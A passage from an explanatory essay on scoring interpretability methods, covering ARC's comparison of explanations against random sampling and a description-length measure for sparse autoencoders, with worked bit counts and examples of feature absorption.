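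ARC now relies more on a simpler score, which is how closely an explanation estimates the network's true accuracy for a given amount of computation. The baseline is to run the network on random inputs and count the errors, which explains nothing but is hard to beat. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this with an explanation of the 432-parameter network.

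An explanation that only stated the accuracy could do well on this score without explaining anything. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC therefore requires the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They calculated the averages and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running any inputs. Their estimates were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, across a ten-million-fold range of compute, and sometimes had less than a hundredth of the error. ARC has since launched a public contest on random networks with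 the platform AIcrowd. The contest has an objective score and a strong baseline, but these networks contain no learned procedure to discover.

### Counting the bits a dictionary needs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, scored sparse autoencoders by description length. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. You send the autoencoder's dictionary once, and then for each token you send which latents are active and how strongly. The cost per token is at most roughly

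bits = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits used for each strength. For one GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, it takes 14.6 bits to name a latent and 7 to give its strength. With 65 latents active, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. The comparison is somewhat generous to the autoencoder, which explains only 93% of the variance.

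The precision used for the strengths can change which dictionary scores best. Suppose two dictionaries have the same error. One has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40, and the other has 1,048,576 latents and an L0 of 32. The second is sparser, but it takes 20 bits to name one of its latents instead of 14. With 7-bit strengths, the first dictionary has the shorter description, at 840 bits compared with 864. With 12-bit strengths, the second is shorter, at 1,024 bits compared with 1,040. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision by rounding the strengths until the error reaches a set limit. Someone has to choose that limit, so their score also has to be read together with the error allowed.

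They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with equal error. The sparsest autoencoder had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but they did not repeat the search on a language model.

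The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which matters for the absurd dictionary with one latent for every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this dictionary needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is fewer than sending the activations directly would take. That figure assumes an entry for every possible 128-token text. With entries only for the activations in a dataset of 500 million tokens, the description length falls to about 36 bits per token, far below the real autoencoder's 1,405.

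Including the dictionary in the description length fixes this. The autoencoder's dictionary adds about 0.3 bits per token when spread over 500 million tokens. The absurd dictionary needs a new entry for each activation, which adds 5,376 bits per token, so using it takes more bits than sending the activations directly.

### The same features under two codes

Description length can also discourage needless latents. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French, 10% are about law, and the two properties are independent, so 1% of tokens have both. A dictionary could have one latent for each property, or add a third for French law that replaces the other two when both apply. The third latent lowers the average number of active latents per token (L0) from 0.20 to 0.19, so the larger dictionary scores better on sparsity. But with the most efficient code for each latent, the average number of bits needed to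 send which latents are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. If French and law usually occurred together, the third latent would reduce the number of bits.

When one feature includes another, the result depends on the code. Suppose 10% of tokens are about animals and half of those are about birds.

| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" and "animal other than a bird" | each latent separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
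| "animal" and "bird" | each latent separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "animal" and "bird" | "bird" only when "animal" is active | 0.15 | 0.569 |

With the simple code, the best-scoring dictionary has an "animal" latent that is inactive on birds, a fault called absorption. With a code that uses the fact that all birds are animals, the natural pair of latents scores slightly better. Ayonrinde and colleagues take this as a reason to design autoencoders with latents arranged in trees. That seems sensible, but researchers must decide what kinds of structure the code may use before they can use the score to judge which dictionary is better.

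### Short explanations that people can't read

A short description can be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity, which requires that a person can understand each latent separately and needs nothing more to understand several together. The number of bits doesn't measure this. They also acknowledge that somebody still has to work out what each latent means, so a dictionary could have the shortest description and still be full of latents that nobody can label.

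Gross and colleagues learned some things from their proofs, such as that one part of the network hardly depends on the last number. But they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. People had already found the main mechanism by ordinary inspection.

ARC doesn't require explanations to be readable. It wants an algorithm that can use an explanation to estimate, for example, how often a model would do something catastrophic, even when this is too rare to find by sampling. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and, in ARC's words, "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Making these estimates is a reasonable goal for safety, but a high score would show that a computer can predict the network, not that a person understands it. In *AlgZoo*, ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.
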